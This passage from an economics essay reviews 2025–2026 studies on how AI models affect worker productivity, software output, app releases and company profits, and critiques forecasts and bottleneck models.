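The elasticities are calculated from the time saved. A translator who takes 12.3 per cent less time per task completes 14 per cent more tasks per minute. If that gain comes from a tenfold increase in compute, the elasticity is about 0.06. Both elasticities are within the range Thompson and colleagues reported for their five fields. Moving up one model generation, which took about 70 times the compute, cut the translators' time by 22.7 per cent.

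Translators gained more from having any AI model than from having a bigger one. On average, those with AI took 31 per cent less time than those without, and getting the same saving from a bigger model would take about 700 times the compute. Bigger models mainly helped slower translators. Ten times the compute cut the time taken by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slow on the first task, and by 4.9 per cent for those who had been fast.

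The second experiment is much less conclusive about compute, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 16 per cent less time to 6 per cent more. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly improvement to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but with an interval that wide, compute's share could be anywhere from none to all of it.

Merali's other headline result, that each year of model progress cut task time by 8 per cent, has a different weakness. He ranked models by the months between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and their release, and counted people without AI as month zero. The slope therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having one at all. This greatly affects the results for quality. Grades on written and analytical tasks rose by nearly 0.4 points a year when people without AI were included, but did not rise with compute among people who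 had AI.

The models themselves did improve. When Merali had unedited answers from 11 models graded, a tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point. The best models scored above 6, while people working alone averaged 3.5. In this experiment, people working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali calls this a loss in the "last mile". It might shrink as people learn when to leave a good draft alone.

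Merali forecasts that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 per cent) by labour's share of costs (57 per cent) and an average productivity gain of 175 per cent. To get the 175 per cent, he starts from his finding that AI raised earnings per minute by 81 per cent, then assumes that the time each task takes will fall by 8 per cent a year for the next five years.

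The 81 per cent figure looks too high because Merali divided a gain of $0.56 by $0.69, the constant in his regression, which describes only one reference group. In his other regression, the average for all workers without AI is $0.98, which makes the gain 57 per cent and the ten-year forecast about 16 per cent.

Average time per task also fell by only 6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Average earnings per minute can rise much more if a few people finish very fast. If five workers each take 25 minutes and one of them cuts that to 5, the average time falls by 16 per cent, but average earnings per minute rise by 80 per cent. A forecast based on the 6 per cent fall in time would be about 7 per cent over the decade, which happens to match the 6.9 per cent that Merali forecast from the translation experiment.

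His participants used a plain chat window with few tools, and he tested models released by 2025. He found gains, including bonuses, of only $0.34 a minute on tasks that needed other software, such as spreadsheets and email, compared with $1.58 on the rest. Newer AI agents can operate such software themselves, and programmers have used them the most.

### A software company that tried to double its output

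Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague reviews before accepting. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

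The company reached that level in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise was unrelated to each developer's own use of AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month, and estimated that by April 2026 AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

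The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly bill for Claude Code, the main tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, an elasticity of about 0.18. The true elasticity may be somewhat higher, because developers were giving up another tool, Cursor, whose cost isn't in the bill. Even so, the spending could be worthwhile. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 pays for itself once it raises useful output by 6 per cent.

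The usefulness of the added output is harder to judge, because the company could not check it as thoroughly as before. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many on average. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

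The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. If that is a good guide to quality, the company lost little by reviewing less, and part of the bottleneck was unnecessary review. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and anything that makes the program harder to maintain. They also consider the company close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started in 2022 or later, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant.

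Other organisations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from a few very active accounts.

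### From lines of code to software that people use

A pull request is several steps away from a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from exactly a year earlier, before most people had such tools, and compared the two developers' output over the following months.

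The table shows the increase at each stage after 21 to 30 weeks. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. The last column adds agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
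| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Developers with all the tools saved nearly three times as many sets of changes as before, but published only 30 per cent more releases (versions for others to use).

The top rows exaggerate the gain, because AI tends to write wordier code. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found that their commits rose by 23 per cent in the long run. Even if timing caused that whole rise, it would explain only a small part of the 180 per cent. Timing could explain more of the small gain in releases, although the effects of the non-AI tools also shrank at later stages.

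Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated a far smaller effect from 30 million commits. AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but had raised quarterly code output by only 3.6 per cent. Demirer and colleagues studied people who had chosen to adopt the tools, and they included newer agents, which probably explains much of the difference.

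Developers are releasing more software, but use of new products has not grown. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months stayed flat or fell, and the same was true on Android phones. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

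Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers gained little, even from small apps that suit them better than the ones they had, but this slightly overstates the case. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third. Users also need time to find new software, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether apps have few ratings because they are poor or because users have yet to find them. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

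### What happens when only one input becomes cheap

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. The standard production function has an elasticity of 1. The figures for autocomplete fit best with 0.25, which gives:

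output = (0.75 · x<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here x is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage, and both x and output equal 1 before AI. Human effort stays the same. With autocomplete, lines of code rise 3.28-fold, and the formula predicts 55 per cent more files, close to the 51 per cent in the table. When applied to each later stage in turn, the formula predicts 9 per cent more releases.

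If x grows without limit, its term disappears and output at the next stage approaches 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.59. Unlimited free code would produce at most 59 per cent more files and, after the remaining stages, only 9 per cent more releases. This is an economic form of Amdahl's law in which people are the slow part.

The model is simple, and Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit five numbers, so the exact limit isn't reliable. Agents have already raised releases by 20 per cent, more than the model predicts, because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages. How far it narrows depends on whether companies trust AI to approve changes as well as write them.

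Outside software, many of the slow stages are not information work. An architect who can draw plans in an afternoon still has to wait for planning permission and for builders. If designing a drug takes one year of a ten-year programme, and laboratory work, patient trials and regulatory approval take the other nine, instant design gets the drug to patients only a year sooner. More compute might also help choose drugs that are less likely to fail, which could be worth more than the year saved, but those drugs would still need trials.

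Limited demand can hold back output too. People have only so many hours a day to use apps, so new ones mostly compete for the same time. As an input gets cheaper, buyers may spend a smaller share of their money on it and more on whatever is still scarce. This is how the price of computing could fall for decades without computers earning much more than a few per cent of national income. It also makes Altman's claim about value less likely to hold, because rising intelligence would have to be worth more and more while other things stayed scarce.

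### What companies report about profits

Profits depend even less directly on the original task. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Eighty per cent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax. That was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38 to 44 per cent.

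Profits from AI could have grown even though the share stayed at 37 per cent, because a company that earned $1 million from AI last year and $10 million this year would answer yes both times. A better sign is the share of organisations that attribute a significant effect, and at least 5 per cent of their profit, to AI, but that was also flat, at about 6 per cent. All these figures are people's own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI.

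Workers can become more productive without raising profits if they use the time saved for tasks that earn nothing, or if competitors make the same savings and prices fall. The cost of AI can also cancel the benefit. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs, such as charges for tokens, had limited their use of AI.

### Slow adoption and missing benefits

Optimists reply that it is too early to look for large effects. According to research cited by He and colleagues, the computers businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained people and let more of them make decisions. Electricity followed a similar course. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Decades later, they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work,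 and output per worker rose quickly.

Data from the software company give some support for this over a shorter period. In He and colleagues' month-by-month estimates, a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when the developer first adopted AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months of use. Learning may not be the main reason, because the models also improved over those months and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that early Claude Code users' gains followed the release of better models, which suggests that the models mattered more than practice.

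Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. When a company's staff spend a year redesigning how they work, the statistics include their hours but mostly leave out the new methods they create. When the company later produces more, the statistics show a gain that came from that earlier work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It is a good reason not to treat flat profits in 2026 as the final result, but it doesn't predict how large the later gain will be. The gain from earlier computers lasted about a decade.

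National statistics also leave out some benefits. Gross domestic product mainly counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that saves someone an evening of form-filling adds almost nothing to it. Economists made the same argument about free internet services when productivity growth slowed after 2004. In 2017 Syverson compared estimates of those benefits with the output lost to the slowdown, and found that the benefits were far too small to explain the slowdown.

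Software that companies write for themselves may be a larger gap in measures of AI's contribution to output. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product or feature because it could build one with AI. National accounts generally value such software at what it costs to make. If a company spends $10,000 building a tool instead of buying one for $100,000, recorded investment in software is $90,000 lower, even if the tool works just as well.
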